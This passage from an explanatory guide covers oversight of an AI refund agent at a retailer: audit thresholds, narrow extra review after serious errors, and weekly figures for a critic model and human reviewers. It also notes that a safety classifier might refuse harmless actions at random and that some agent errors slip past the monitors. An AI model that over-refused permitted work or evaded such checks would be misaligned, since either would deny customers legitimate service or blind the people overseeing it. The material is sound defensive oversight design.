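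The retailer should tighten the rules the same day a serious error occurs. It has to define in advance which errors count as serious, such as sending money to a stranger or losing more than $500. A single error is little evidence of the error rate, but it proves that this kind of failure can happen.

After an error, the extra review should be as narrow as the known cause allows. Suppose the agent refunds the wrong person because two accounts were merged. Reviewing the 100 weekly refunds on merged accounts costs $400, while reviewing all 3,000 costs $12,000 and needs far more reviewers than the retailer has. Until someone finds the cause, the extra review should cover every refund that might share it. The retailer should end the extra review after fixing the cause and rerunning the failed case, not just because a week has passed without another error.

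When the error rate changes by an ordinary amount, the retailer risks reacting to noise. Over four weeks, the 5% audit should find about 11 errors among released refunds. If the retailer tightened the threshold whenever it found 11 or more and loosened it whenever it found fewer, it would change the threshold every time, even if nothing else had changed.

Two separate limits avoid this. The retailer could consider tightening at 18 or more errors and loosening at four or fewer, and otherwise do nothing. If the true error rate stays the same, the audit's error count reaches each limit about 2% of the time. If the true rate doubles, the count reaches the upper limit in about four periods out of five. After any change, the retailer should wait a full four weeks before making another, unless a serious error occurs.

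### What to watch each week

Trębacz and colleagues list what OpenAI monitors for Auto-review: how often Codex asks for approval, how often the reviewer approves or refuses, how much delay it adds, how often users overrule it, and which commands it often flags. These figures show how much friction the system causes, but none measures the harmful actions it lets through, so the retailer needs the audit to measure those.

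| Weekly figure | What a change may mean |
|---|---|
| Share of calls sent to people | The critic, the agent or the customers have changed |
| Share of reviewed calls that people refuse | The agent has changed, or reviewers have become more or less careful |
| Weighted estimate of errors among released calls | The agent is making more or fewer errors that the signals miss |
| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Reviews have become more or less reliable |
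| Average wait and longest waits | The queue is too long for its reviewers |
| Money released without review | The agent is more generous, or customers are splitting claims |
| Complaints, repeat contacts and overruled decisions | There may be a new problem to investigate |
| Critic scores and failures to respond | The critic has changed or is unavailable |

No figure in the table is enough by itself. Gusto found that about 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026 contained an auto mode refusal, which Vorwerck takes as evidence that the classifier is useful. But a classifier that refused harmless actions at random could produce the same figure. Someone has to check a sample of the refusals to tell the difference.

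The retailer should also count the critic's failures to respond separately from its flags, because otherwise an overloaded server could look like a surge in bad refunds. In Codex, OpenAI separates the two and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. OpenAI also keeps records of past reviews by default, so that users can analyze them before changing a policy or permission.

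The retailer should split these figures by tool and by customer group, such as new customers or those who write in a second language. If new customers account for 600 of the refunds released each week, a 5% audit checks only 30 of them. The retailer can examine this group's review rates and waiting times weekly, but it should combine about three months of audits before comparing error rates.

Splitting the figures by tool and customer group also creates false alarms. Tracking eight figures for each combination of three tools and four customer groups produces 96 numbers a week. If each has a 5% chance of looking unusual when nothing is wrong, there will be about five false alarms a week on average. The retailer should therefore let only a few signals change the rules automatically, such as a serious error or reaching the daily cap on unreviewed refunds, and have a person investigate the others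 first.
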